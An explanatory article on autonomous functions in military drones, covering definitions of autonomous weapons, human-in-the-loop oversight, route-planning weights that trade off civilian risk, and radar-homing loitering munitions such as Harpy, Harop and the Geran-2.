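# Military drones that plan their own routes and find their own targets: air defences, missile launchers, command posts and human oversight

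## What the drone does by itself and what people still decide

Military drones fly without a crew on board. They range from high-altitude surveillance aircraft to loitering munitions, expendable armed drones that wait over an area and then dive on a target. Many have a pilot on the ground who steers them by radio and decides what, if anything, they strike. On others, software does part of that work. It can hold a course, plan a route around dangerous areas, pick out vehicles in a camera image or steer the drone into one.

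In the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that homes on radar signals, could already find and attack radars without an operator. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 loitering munitions with automated or autonomous functions, which at least 16 states had acquired. The United States now wants far more uncrewed weapons. It plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters and aims to have a first working capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

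People use the word "autonomous" both for drones that find their own way across a mountain range and for drones that choose their own targets. Both act without an operator, but they raise quite different questions about law and oversight. Dividing a mission into separate tasks helps to tell them apart.

### Six steps of one mission

Suppose a commander believes a mobile missile launcher is hidden in a wooded valley and sends an armed drone to find and destroy it. The mission requires six steps, and either a person or a machine can do each of them.

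| Step | What has to happen | If a person does it | If software does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating | Hold the aircraft on course | A pilot steers by the camera picture | An autopilot follows satellite positions or landmarks |
| Planning a route | Choose a path that balances distance, fuel, danger and forbidden areas | Staff draw the path before take-off | A computer works out the path and may revise it in flight |
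| Detecting | Notice that something stands out among the trees | An analyst watches the video | Software flags an unusual shape or heat source |
| Classifying | Settle what the object is: launcher, lorry or tractor | The analyst compares it with known vehicles | Software matches it to a stored description |
| Selecting | Decide to attack this particular object | An officer gives the order | Software treats any match as a target |
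| Attacking | Bring a weapon onto the object | The pilot guides the weapon to impact | The weapon homes in by itself |

Armed forces can divide tasks between the drone and people in almost any combination, and existing systems differ widely. The MQ-4C Triton, a large American surveillance drone that does not attack targets, can plan its own route to a place its operators name, within limits they set. Bode and Watts class this as autonomy in mobility, which they distinguish from autonomy in targeting.

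Some small Ukrainian attack drones have almost the opposite arrangement. A pilot flies the drone by hand to the area, sees an enemy vehicle on the screen and draws a box around it. Wilson and Donnelly write in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare* that software then flies the last stretch, even if jamming has cut the video and the satellite signal. A person searches for and chooses the target, and the machine takes over only for the attack. At the other extreme, a landmine cannot move, but it "selects" its target in the sense that it explodes under whoever steps on it.

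Automatic target recognition software usually does the detecting and classifying. It assigns objects in sensor data to classes such as "missile launcher" by comparing what the camera, radar or heat sensor picks up with a target profile, a stored pattern that represents a type of target. Most of this software works reliably only on large and clearly specified objects such as tanks, missiles and radar installations, and Bode and Watts note that factors such as background clutter, bad weather and enemy decoys can degrade its performance. One result is false alarms, in which the software wrongly reports an object as a target. For example, it may mistake a tractor under a tree for a military vehicle.

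Classifying an object is different from selecting it as a target, though the two can look like one event on a screen, where a box appears around a vehicle with the word "launcher" beside it. A correct label leaves most of the decision open, because the launcher may be a wreck from last week, belong to friendly troops or stand beside a clinic. Someone has to settle those matters before an attack, or decide in advance that every object matching the profile in a given area may be attacked. In a fully automated mission, that advance decision replaces the judgment about each object.

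### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the operator's role in terms of a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system can attack on its own while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system attacks and nobody can step in.

If the operator is distracted or the radio link fails, a drone with an operator in the loop does not attack, while one with an operator on the loop goes ahead with the attack. The difference therefore matters much more where radio signals are jammed.

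Most loitering munitions on the market are sold as having a human in the loop, meaning that an operator authorises the strike and can call it off. Bode and Watts doubt that this always gives the operator real control, and warn that control over particular targeting decisions may become "more nominal than meaningful". They also concede that open sources show little of what operators do, so outsiders would find it hard to confirm or dismiss this doubt.

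The operator's role can also change while the hardware stays the same. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. The company has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", and the drone can carry out the whole mission cycle alone. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. The drone is therefore reportedly used with more human control than its design requires, and looking at the aircraft would not reveal which arrangement applied on a given day.

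Officials also use "in the loop" loosely. The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop, but in June 2026 a department official told reporters that under the policy a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the supposed requirement a myth. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the policy's 2023 revision, noted that the policy did not contain the phrase.

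### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, uses nearly the same definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026): weapons that can "select and engage one or more targets" by themselves after a person has activated them.

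The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) notes that governments have not agreed on a definition, so it is useful that the ICRC's and the Pentagon's mostly give the same answer on the launcher mission. The ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous just because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that someone has already defined. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous as long as an operator chooses the target, even if software finds, tracks and identifies possible targets, points them out to the operator, times the shot and guides the weapon in. Software could therefore do every task in the table except "selecting" without either body calling the weapon autonomous.

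The two definitions differ in a few places. The ICRC counts mines as crude autonomous weapons, while the American directive excludes them. Another difference concerns missiles that find their target only after launch. The U.S. Department of Defense treats these as semi-autonomous if crews use them so that only the chosen target is likely to come within the seeker's view. The ICRC (2021) lists "certain missiles" used against warships and tanks among the autonomous weapons already in service, so some weapons may well be autonomous under the ICRC's definition but semi-autonomous under the American one.

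A harder difference between the ICRC and American definitions concerns groups of targets. The ICRC's test is whether a person chooses the specific target or targets. Under the American definition, an operator may also choose a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, and leave the weapon to attack its members. The operator could choose "those four launchers on the road", but a weapon sent against a general class, such as "any launcher of this model in the valley", would count as autonomous. Because one approval can cover several attacks, "semi-autonomous" is a little wider than "human in the loop" in the strict sense, although the Congressional Research Service treats the two as equivalent.

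Just Security describes a case in which reconnaissance aircraft spot a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The American text leaves unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The answer looks easier by the ICRC's test, because the commander no longer knows which vehicles the drones will hit, or where, and the weapon has in effect become autonomous on the way.

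Both approaches are hard to check from outside because they depend on what an operator does, which can change overnight. The ICRC observes that many remotely controlled systems can already identify and track targets, and that a software upgrade or even a change of doctrine would be enough to let them attack by themselves. The American wording is also under review. In 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and no new text had appeared by early December.

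### Why armed forces want these functions

The radio link is the weak point of a remotely controlled drone. In Ukraine, jamming regularly cuts small drones off from their pilots, and a drone without its pilot tends to crash or miss. Jammers also drown out or falsify satellite navigation signals. Software that compares the view below with known terrain can keep the drone on course, and software that follows a marked vehicle can finish the attack. The Congressional Research Service says the main expected benefit of autonomous weapons is that they can operate without reliable communications.

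Jamming that cuts the drone's link to its operator is a strong argument for automating some of the steps, but a weaker one for automating all of them. If the operator has marked the launcher before the link fails, the weapon only has to attack the target a person chose. The case for letting software select the target arises when the drone must cross the jammed area before it has seen any targets. The options are then to let it choose, bring it home or lose it.

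The second reason is time. A mobile launcher can fire and drive away within minutes, so it may be gone before a distant operator has studied the drone's video, consulted someone and sent back an approval. Faster detection and classification shorten the search and leave the operator more time to decide. Letting the drone decide as well removes the wait for approval. The ICRC accepts that speed gives a military advantage, but sees a risk that people will lose control over the use of force and that conflicts will escalate.

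A force that needs a pilot for every drone can fly only as many drones as it has pilots. Automatic flight removes much of that burden, and Anduril advertises teams of cheap drones commanded by one operator. But if a dozen drones all report possible targets to the same person, that person has less time to check each one. This encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. Removing the operator from individual strikes would lift this limit on how many drones a force can use, which makes it attractive to a Pentagon that wants them in large numbers.

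Supporters also claim that autonomous weapons would be more accurate. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated identification and attack could hit military targets with less risk to civilians. The ICRC replies that such weapons make targeting less precise, because the user knows less about what the weapon will strike, and when and where. The two sides are partly talking about different steps, choosing a target and hitting it. Good homing software may well hit the chosen vehicle more often than a tired pilot with a flickering picture, but that is no reason to let the software choose the vehicle.

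### Valued targets and the law that protects everything else

Air defences, missile launchers and command posts recur in discussions of these drones because destroying one affects much more than the target itself. A radar and the missiles it guides can keep all enemy aircraft out of a region, so destroying them lets later aircraft in. A launcher can fire repeatedly, so destroying it saves the defender from having to intercept each later missile. A command post directs many units, which may lose coordination without it.

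Air defences, missile launchers and command posts differ considerably in how easily a machine can recognise them. A working radar emits a signal that reveals its position. A launcher has a characteristic shape, although from above and under netting it may look like a lorry. A command post may be just some radios and staff officers in an ordinary house. The ICRC draws a related legal distinction. It calls radars and missiles military objectives "by nature", and finds that armed forces have typically used autonomous weapons only against objects of this kind. Other objects, such as that house, become military objectives only through their use or intended use. Recognising them depends on context that a stored profile captures poorly.

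Three rules of the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, govern any attack on such targets, whatever the weapon:

- **Distinction:** the parties to a conflict may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** they must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
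- **Precautions:** they must take all feasible steps to verify the target and to spare civilians, and must call off an attack if it becomes clear that it would break the other two rules.

How these rules apply to autonomous weapons is disputed internationally, but the ICRC firmly maintains that they bind the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack, and that those people cannot hand the judgement to a machine. In the wooded valley, the software may correctly identify the object under the trees as a launcher, but the commander must still decide whether the presence of families in the farmhouse next to it makes the attack unlawful.

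## Planning a route around air defences: the X-45A flight test of 2005

A drone that plans its own route but does nothing else unaided is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition or the Pentagon's. Its route still determines whose houses it flies over and how likely it is to crash on them. In 2005 the X-45A, an American test aircraft, showed that software could replan such a route in flight.

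### The flights of 2005

The X-45A was a jet without a cockpit, about eight metres long, that Boeing built for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the US Air Force. Two flew between 2002 and 2005 to test whether an uncrewed aircraft could attack air defences. In the early flights they mostly followed instructions that people had written before take-off. AFCEA's *Combat-Survivable Unmanned Aircraft Take Flight* observed at the time that among drone developers "autonomous can mean preprogrammed". Boeing planned five software releases, and the third would move some decisions from the ground operator to the aircraft. Parsch (2005), in *Boeing X-45 / X-46*, dates the first trials of this third release, which included replanning in flight, to October 2004.

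The 52nd flight followed in 2005. As Boeing (2005) described it that June, an X-45A took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California, climbed to 29,000 feet and entered the test range. Several simulated emitters came on, imitating the signals of surface-to-air missile sites, and the onboard software planned a new route that kept the aircraft out of the simulated sites' lethal range. The X-45A then attacked its main target, also simulated, assessed the damage and flew home. According to Boeing, a pilot-operator on the ground managed the aircraft throughout.

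"Managed" is vague, but the company was more exact about the last test, flights 63 and 64, in which two X-45As flew together. In a second release, from August, Boeing (2005) reported that the software planned a route through a 30-by-60-mile area and that the pilot on the ground approved the plan before the aircraft went in. A new simulated threat then appeared, and the aircraft manoeuvred to avoid it. The software worked out which of the two had the best position, weapons and fuel for the attack, and the pilot authorised the attack. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing X-45A J-UCAS* gives the same order of events.

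A person approved the first route and a person approved the attack, but there is no mention in either account of anyone approving the change of route in between. Leaving that change to the aircraft seems sensible over a desert test range, but over a populated area the detour might be the part of the flight that matters most to the people below.

In the final test, the two aircraft also determined "which targets were off-limits", according to a DARPA statement reposted by DefenceTalk. The software presumably applied rules that people had given it beforehand, since a radar signal does not show whether a site is off-limits.

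The 52nd flight is limited evidence of how the X-45A would perform in combat, because nobody fired at the aircraft and the missile sites were only simulated signals. The flight showed that the software could respond to threats that emitted signals, but not whether the X-45A would have survived real missiles or picked out real radars among the other signals of a war. NASA's *X-45 Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle (UCAV)* explains that the team could also rehearse each mission in advance by flying the X-45A's computers on an older jet, a T-33. This is good engineering, but the rehearsals would not include the actions of a real missile crew.

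The account of the 52nd flight also comes from the manufacturer, which used the same release to promote its next model, the X-45C. The account gives no figures for failed attempts or for the length of the detour. Boeing had reason to want good news. Trimble reported in *Flight International* that spring that officials were still debating the programme's future and expected a $1 billion funding cut. *Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems (J-UCAS)*, an entry in the Pentagon's annual test report for 2004, classed the programme as a technology demonstration, with operational assessments expected between fiscal years 2007 and 2012. The Pentagon cancelled the joint programme in early 2006, before any of these assessments was due.

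### How a planner compares routes

Boeing did not explain how its software picked the new route, but researchers have published the general principle. A planner divides the map into small cells, gives each one a penalty, and searches for the path with the lowest total. *UGV-Conditioned Multi-UAV Informative Planning on a Shared Exposure Belief* (2026) applies this to a ground vehicle that follows a route while drones scout ahead of it. The total is the travel time plus a weight multiplied by the exposure to danger, which depends on how dangerous each cell is and how long the vehicle stays in it. When a drone detects a new threat zone, the penalties change and the planner searches again, much as a car's navigation system does when there is a traffic jam ahead.

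The weight sets how much extra travel time the planner will accept to avoid a given amount of danger. At zero, the planner takes the quickest path regardless of danger, while at a very high value it takes enormous detours. The right weight can't be measured from the terrain, because it depends on how much time someone is willing to give up to reduce the danger.

Suppose a drone can reach the valley by three routes. One crosses farmland and passes close to a known missile site, another goes over a town, and the third takes a long detour by the coast. For each route, the planner adds the distance in kilometres, the danger to the drone multiplied by 2, and the risk to civilians multiplied by a weight that someone has to choose. All the numbers here are invented.

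| Route | Distance | Danger to drone | Risk to civilians | Score if civilian weight is 0 | Score if it is 1 | Score if it is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 100 | 50 | 5 | 200 | 205 | 210 |
| Town | 120 | 10 | 40 | **140** | **180** | 220 |
| Coast | 170 | 10 | 5 | 190 | 195 | **200** |

The drone flies over the town when the civilian weight is 0 or 1, because that route has the lowest score, and goes round by the coast when the weight is 2. The route changes at a weight of about 1.4. The map, the missile site and the number of townspeople are the same in every column, so only the weight accounts for the change.

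If the force that owns the drone regards it as expendable and halves the weight on danger, while keeping the civilian weight at 2, the farmland route has the lowest total, at 160, compared with 190 for the coast and 210 for the town. A cheap drone might therefore be easier to keep away from towns than an expensive one, because its owner would lose less if it were shot down.

Now suppose that both weights are 2, the drone is heading for the coast, and a second missile site appears between the coast and the farmland. The danger on the coast route rises from 10 to 40, and on the farmland route from 50 to 70. The new scores are 260 for the coast, 250 for the farmland and 220 for the town. The drone turns towards the town, although the same weights kept it away a minute earlier. Whatever weight is given to civilian risk, enough danger on the other routes will make the drone choose the town. Marking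 the town as a forbidden area before launch would have removed that route from the comparison.

Adding up the risks in this way also hides a connection between them. *Third Party Risk Modelling and Assessment for Safe UAV Path Planning* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) uses a more careful measure for civilian drones over cities. It calculates expected pedestrian deaths by multiplying the probability that the drone crashes, the number of people it would hit and the share of them it would kill. The probability of a crash depends mainly on the aircraft's reliability in peacetime, but in war it also depends on the missile site. A route that brings the drone under fire above a town is therefore worse than the two separate entries in the table suggest.

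### Who sets the weights

In many planners, an engineer sets these weights long before the flight. Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, point out that such software typically considers only the factors its designers identified at the start and gives them fixed weights. Operators may find the result hard to understand, and the software copes badly when priorities change. In the example above, if an engineer had entered 1 instead of 2, the drone would have flown over the town, and the operator would have seen only the route as a line on a map.

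A factor that the designers leave out effectively has a weight of zero. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people planned missions for several drones and could adjust five factors: target value, risk, the share of missiles used, distance and time. The five factors did not expressly include harm to civilians.

One remedy is to let operators change the weights themselves. Clare and colleagues tried this in a simulation in which one person supervised several uncrewed vehicles, identified targets and approved missile launches. Some operators could tell the planner to pursue one goal at a time, while others could combine several. People rated their performance and confidence highest when they could combine goals, and they understood the situation better, but their missions did not go significantly better or worse.

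The earlier experiment, which had only six participants, showed a difficulty in judging such systems. The version in which people could not change the weights produced the best plans, as measured by target value and time. But that measure ignored the limits on risk that the participants had set. Whether they planned badly depends on whether their plans are judged by that measure or by their own priorities.

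Oversight is therefore still needed when the operator sets the weights. An operator who is short of time and wants the mission to succeed has a motive to lower the weight given to civilians, and may not fully realise what the change means for them. An engineer has more time but knows nothing about the particular town. The people who plan an attack have a duty to take precautions, and it is hard to see how a commander could carry out that duty without knowing how much weight the planning software gives to the lives of people under the route. Someone with authority should set that weight, and there should be a record of who it was.

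### When the map is wrong

A planner can compare routes correctly and still choose a bad one if its map is out of date. If a missile unit has moved since the last reconnaissance, the drone detours around an empty field, possibly over people, and may fly straight towards the unit's new position. The route's score does not show this error, because it is just as precise when calculated from last week's positions as from today's.

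Software that learns about radars from their signals, as weapons that home on radars also do, cannot detect a radar that is switched off. A planner that counts every unmarked cell as safe can therefore misjudge the area around that radar. The planner in *UGV-Conditioned Multi-UAV Informative Planning on a Shared Exposure Belief* instead raises the penalty for crossing a cell when the danger there is uncertain. This is more prudent, but a town that reconnaissance aircraft watch every day may then have a lower penalty than hills nobody has surveyed. Avoiding possible missiles could therefore push a drone towards people unless the planner separately gives enough weight to civilian risk.

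Estimates of civilian risk can also be wrong. Pang and colleagues criticise earlier models for rarely accounting for how people move around a city. Their own model estimates crowds from an area's average population and its distance from places that attract visitors. In a war, half the town may have fled to farms along the supposedly safe route, and a planner using the last census would send the drone over them.

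A plan based on a correct map can still fail if conditions change. In *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems*, Gaiewski, Vecherin and colleagues (2026) argue that current methods aim for efficiency and rarely consider whether a mission can withstand a disruption or recover from one. For a group of surveillance drones, they propose letting the planned stops overlap and adapting the mission on the way. Such a plan looks wasteful when judged only on efficiency, but it is useful when something goes wrong.

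A person who checks the route before the drone flies it might catch some of these errors, as the pilot on the ground could have done with the X-45A's first plan. An experiment with airline pilots suggests that such checks help but still miss some errors. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 pilots a simulated flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio with thunderstorms in the way. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain and proposed a poor route between two severe storms. Four of the ten pilots who received this suggestion automatically chose the poor route. So did three of the ten who could ask the computer for a route within limits they set, and one of the ten who had to sketch their own routes.

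The groups were small, so the difference may be partly chance. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic suggestion worked out alternatives in detail, so blind trust, the simplest form of automation bias, does not fully explain the difference either. Several of them found a fault in the better route, rejected it and returned to the computer's proposal without examining that one as strictly. The computer helped in an easier case, where four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose a direction that used more fuel and took longer, and none of those with automatic suggestions did. Drone operators may therefore need to see rival routes and the doubts about each, since they are likely to check a single proposal with an "approve" button less strictly.

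### Have Raider II: replanning without a radio link

Approval in flight also requires a working radio link. The US Air Force and Lockheed Martin removed that link in a two-week series of flights called Have Raider II, which Lockheed Martin (2017) announced that April. An experimental F-16 fighter stood in for the drone and flew simulated attacks on ground targets. The tests were meant to show that the aircraft's software could plan such a mission, react to new threats and cope with equipment failures, departures from the route and a loss of communication.

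Air & Space's *Military Drones Can Now Deal With Threats on Their Own* describes a test in which an F-16, flying to a target that people had assigned, received a report of an unexpected simulated missile site. Its software rerouted around the site and continued the attack. The testers then cut the datalink and added more missile sites and targets, and a Lockheed manager reported that the aircraft reacted as they had hoped. Student test pilots later flew the same missions without knowing what was coming, so that the team could compare their responses with the software's. The team had not finished the evaluation when the article appeared.

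The comparison with human pilots is an advance on what Boeing reported about the X-45A. But in the first scenario the F-16 did not have to find the missile site, because the message gave its location. The test is therefore better evidence of replanning with good information than of replanning in a real war, where maps may be out of date and radars may not be transmitting. Lockheed stressed that this was a demonstration and that the software as a whole would need years to become operational.

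Another Lockheed manager praised the computer because it could "follow the mission intent to the letter". This is a virtue only if the people who prepared the mission included all their intentions. The company's *Unmanned Military Case Study* lists, among the software's requirements, carrying out tasks according to the operator's priorities and replanning to minimise exposure to the threat. If the new route crossed a crowded town, a human pilot who saw it might turn away without instructions, but a planner with no entry for the town would fly over it, and nobody could intervene once the link was lost.

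When the communications link works, software can offer options and let a person choose. In a demonstration that Lockheed Martin (2025) announced in December 2025, a small drone had a simulated fuel problem, and software in the ground control system produced new plans within seconds. DroneXL (2026) reports that the operator picked one, and the software then gave the remaining tasks to a second drone and sent the first one home. According to Defence Blog's *Japan evaluates autonomous flight-path technology*, Japan's defence procurement agency tested automatically generated flight paths in 2025 with a drone just over a metre long, and measured the workload of a helicopter pilot who controlled it from the cockpit. A pilot in that position may have little attention left for comparing routes.

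### Flight plans from language models

Flight planners can also have too much to attend to. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, notes that a trained expert now makes every decision in a drone's flight plan and might soon have to prepare hundreds or thousands of plans. Its ASCEND project, which began as a planner for search and rescue, divided the work among three AI agents, programs that use a large language model to carry out tasks in several steps. One agent coordinated the others, one looked up information such as weather, no-fly zones and adversaries' positions, and one wrote the plan.

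In a test, the team asked for a route from Biggs Airfield in Texas to the Rio Grande, along the river for seven miles and back. The agents found the most direct route that avoided the no-fly zones and kept to the altitude limits. A smaller and cheaper model had failed at mission planning altogether. In October 2025 the team passed its work to a US Federal Aviation Administration programme. The Pentagon is sponsoring a further project, and army units including the 101st Airborne have shown interest.

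The right route for the Texas flight was clearly the shortest one that stayed out of the forbidden zones. None of the three invented routes to the valley is clearly right, and using a language model to choose among them makes oversight harder in one respect. An inspector can open a conventional planner, find the weight it gives to civilians and ask who chose that number. A language model that weighs the facts against a mission's goals may contain no such number, and rewording the request could change how it weighs them. Inspectors would have to test the planner on many invented missions and see which routes it chooses.

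Engineers can also surround the model with fixed rules. In *AeroGen*, Astu and Simmhan (2026) call direct prompting of language models unreliable for civilian drone missions. When they supplied flight limits and information about the drone and its surroundings in a structured form, success on missions that involved analysing what the drone saw rose from 8% to 100%. The system in *PEACE* (2026) adds a separate program that checks each plan against safety constraints before the drone flies it. Such a check would stop a plan that crosses a forbidden zone, but it would allow a route over the town if nobody had marked the town as forbidden, even when the route along the coast was clear.

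## Attacking radars by their signals: Harpy and its successors

The Harpy finds air-defence radars by following the signals they must transmit to detect aircraft. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed the roughly 130-kilogram weapon in the 1980s and 1990s to attack increasingly sophisticated air defences.

Before launch, the crew sets an area to search and the frequency bands of the radars they want to destroy. As Bode and Watts describe it, the Harpy then flies to the area by itself, circles and searches for signals in those bands. When it finds one, it can dive on the source without an operator's supervision. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy can break off and resume circling. The manufacturer advertises an endurance of nine hours. The crew has decided to attack any matching radar that transmits in the area during that time, but does not know which one the Harpy will hit.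 That makes it an autonomous weapon under both the ICRC's and the Pentagon's definitions.

China bought Harpys in 1994 for about $55 million, according to Wikipedia's *IAI Harpy*, and India, South Korea and Turkey bought them too. When China sent its Harpys back to Israel for an upgrade in 2004, they became the focus of an American effort to keep advanced military technology from China.

Bode and Watts consider it unclear whether any force has used weapons like Harpy in their autonomous mode. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls the weapon "fully autonomous" and advertises more than 40 years of field experience and "unmatched mission success in combat", but names no war, date or target. If the 40-year figure were right, Harpy would have entered service before the end of 1985, which is hard to reconcile with development that continued into the 1990s.

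### Harop and the operator's camera

IAI began work on a successor, the Harop, in the late 1990s and showed it in public in 2009. Like the Harpy, it can attack radars, but it also carries a daylight and infrared camera that sends video to an operator. The Harop flies by itself to a holding area and waits. The operator then directs it to the target area, selects a target on the video and orders the attack. The operator can also call off the dive and try again with the same drone.

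Bode and Watts identify four points at which a person can control a weapon like the Harop: choosing the area, redirecting the drone in flight, inspecting the target before approving the attack, and aborting the attack. When a Harpy operates autonomously, a person controls only the area and the other settings chosen before launch.

The Harpy and the Harop may be more alike than they seem. IAI added a datalink to the Harpy in the early 2000s so that operators could designate targets remotely, and some analysts describe the Harop as homing on radars autonomously. Bode and Watts think the Harop may be technically able to attack without human assessment, though its crews currently keep an operator in the loop.

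A third model, the Mini Harpy of 2019, combines the radar seeker with the camera. Janes quotes IAI's assurance that operators have control "up to the last moment". But IAI also advertises the Mini Harpy as both "fully autonomous" and operator-controlled, and as able to strike both targets that emit signals and those that don't. Whether the autonomous mode covers silent targets is very important, because the weapon would then have to recognise them from images, which is much harder.

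### What a radar signal identifies

Radars transmit on particular frequencies and in particular pulse patterns, so a receiver can recognise one by comparing a few measurements with stored values. Very little else in the countryside produces a similar signal. Image software might mistake a tractor for a military vehicle, but a tractor does not transmit like a radar that guides missiles.

A radar's signal is a narrower description of a target than an image is, because a vehicle's appearance changes with the angle, the light, the season and the mud on its sides. Software that recognises vehicles from images has to allow for this variation, and the more it allows, the more harmless objects will match.

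The description can still match the wrong transmitter. Airports, ships and weather services also use radars, and an enemy can set up transmitters as decoys. Opposing armies sometimes own the same Soviet-designed radar, so even an exact match may not show whose it is. Much therefore depends on how narrowly the crew defines the signals before launch. A broad definition is more likely to cover an unfamiliar enemy radar, but also more likely to cover one that the crew never meant to attack.

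### What the signal leaves out

A camera picture is harder to classify than a radar signal, but it shows the target's surroundings, which the signal does not. Suppose a commander launches a Harpy at six in the morning to clear the way for an air raid at noon. At eight the crew of an enemy radar drive it into a village and park beside a school. At ten the commander's superiors cancel the raid. At eleven the crew switch the radar on, and the Harpy dives on it.

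The radar's signal is the same at eleven as it would have been at six, but the legal position is very different. The likely harm to civilians has risen, and the military advantage has fallen because no aircraft are coming. Either change could make the attack disproportionate. The radar's crew may have broken the law by parking beside a school, but the attacker still has a duty to spare the children.

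The Harpy's ability to break off an attack does not help here, because it breaks off when it loses the radar's signal, not when civilians are present. A silent radar also makes it harder to judge whether an attack is still necessary. If the crew keep the radar switched off for fear of a Harpy, the attacker's aircraft may be able to pass, which was the purpose of the mission, and destroying the radar an hour later could add little.

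The ICRC holds that commanders must establish in advance that every strike the weapon could carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. They must also take account of changes they can reasonably foresee. A mobile radar moving into a village is one such change. The commander in the example could have limited the search to uninhabited hills and to the half hour before the raid.

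Such limits would remove much of the weapon's appeal. IAI advertises that forces can launch the Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location". But the less a commander knows about where the radars are, the larger the search area must be, and the harder it is to vouch for every possible strike within it.

The Harop's operator might see the school on the screen, but a camera pointed at a radar shows only a small area and cannot show who is inside a building. If the raid were cancelled, a radio message to the operator and a working abort command would be enough to stop the attack, without a camera. Even a weapon that can only detect signals would therefore be considerably safer if someone could call it back.

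### Hits and claims in Nagorno-Karabakh and Pakistan

Most of the public evidence from combat concerns the Harop. In April 2016, during fighting between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh, footage appeared to show one in flight. An Armenian defence ministry spokesman said a Harop had hit a bus carrying military volunteers, killing seven. A bus does not transmit like a radar, so if his account is correct, an operator probably chose the target using the drone's video feed. Bode and Watts caution that outsiders do not know how much control the operator had.

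Azerbaijan had about 50 Harops when full-scale war broke out in September 2020. The most prominent claims about their use concern the S-300, a large Soviet-designed air-defence system. RUSI's *The Democratisation of Precision Strike in the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict*, written during the war, reported that a Harop had played a role in a strike on an Armenian S-300 site. Asia Times reported that Azerbaijan claimed to have destroyed an S-300 with a Harop and that Armenia denied it. Azerbaijan's military later said six S-300 systems had been destroyed, Soylu reported in Middle East Eye in 2021.

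An Azerbaijani official told Soylu that Azerbaijan used decoy aircraft to lure out the air defences. CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh* likewise mentions reports of old biplanes converted to remote control. In one account that Bode and Watts quote, the Armenian radars tracked the biplanes and the Harops then homed in on the radars' signals. This would be the closest known parallel to the Harpy's original task, but the evidence is largely what the winning side chose to disclose.

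Independent evidence shows what Azerbaijan destroyed more reliably than which weapon it used. Oryx (2020), a group that catalogues military losses, counted only vehicles and equipment whose loss it could document with photographs or video, so its list is a good check on official totals. But as Bode and Watts point out, such evidence does not identify the type of loitering munition. They think one video suggests a Harop destroyed an S-300 radar. In another case, T-Intelligence's *Azerbaijan adds Armenian S-300 to kill list* (2020) concluded from the size of the blast that the weapon had a heavy warhead and was possibly a ballistic missile. Weapons other than the Harop may therefore have destroyed some of the six claimed S-300 systems.

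Even a confirmed Harop hit on a radar would not show whether the drone homed on a signal or an operator selected the radar on the screen, because the impact looks the same either way. Azerbaijan seems to have used loitering munitions mainly against radars and missile launchers at first, and later against artillery, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas. A weapon that only follows radar signals cannot attack these later targets.

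Evidence from the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 consists mainly of rival official statements. India's defence ministry said on 8 May that its forces had attacked air-defence radars and systems at several places in Pakistan and put one system, at Lahore, out of action. Pakistan's military said that it had shot down 25 Harops, but acknowledged that one drone had hit a military target near Lahore and injured four soldiers. The two sides agree that something got through near Lahore but disagree on the damage, and neither explained how the drone's target was chosen.

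### A radar seeker for the Geran-2

Russia has begun to fit Geran-2 attack drones with passive radar seekers, which detect radar signals without transmitting any. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, the country's military intelligence service, announced this on 12 August in *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026), after its specialists examined parts from Russian weapons. The service says the seekers are meant to find and attack Ukrainian surface-to-air missile systems and radar stations. Ukraine is a party to the war, but parts in its possession are stronger evidence than a battlefield claim. The announcement does not include the number of drones with the seeker or any reports of hits.

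The Geran-2 is the Russian version of the Iranian Shahed-136. Analysts cited by Bode and Watts describe the Shahed-136 as a weapon for stationary targets, which flies to coordinates that a person enters before launch. A seeker could make such an attack more accurate by guiding the drone over the last stretch to a radar whose position the crew already knew. But Russian crews could also send the drone into an area to attack any radar it detects, which would make it an autonomous weapon of the same kind as the Harpy. The wreckage alone might not show which method the crew had used.

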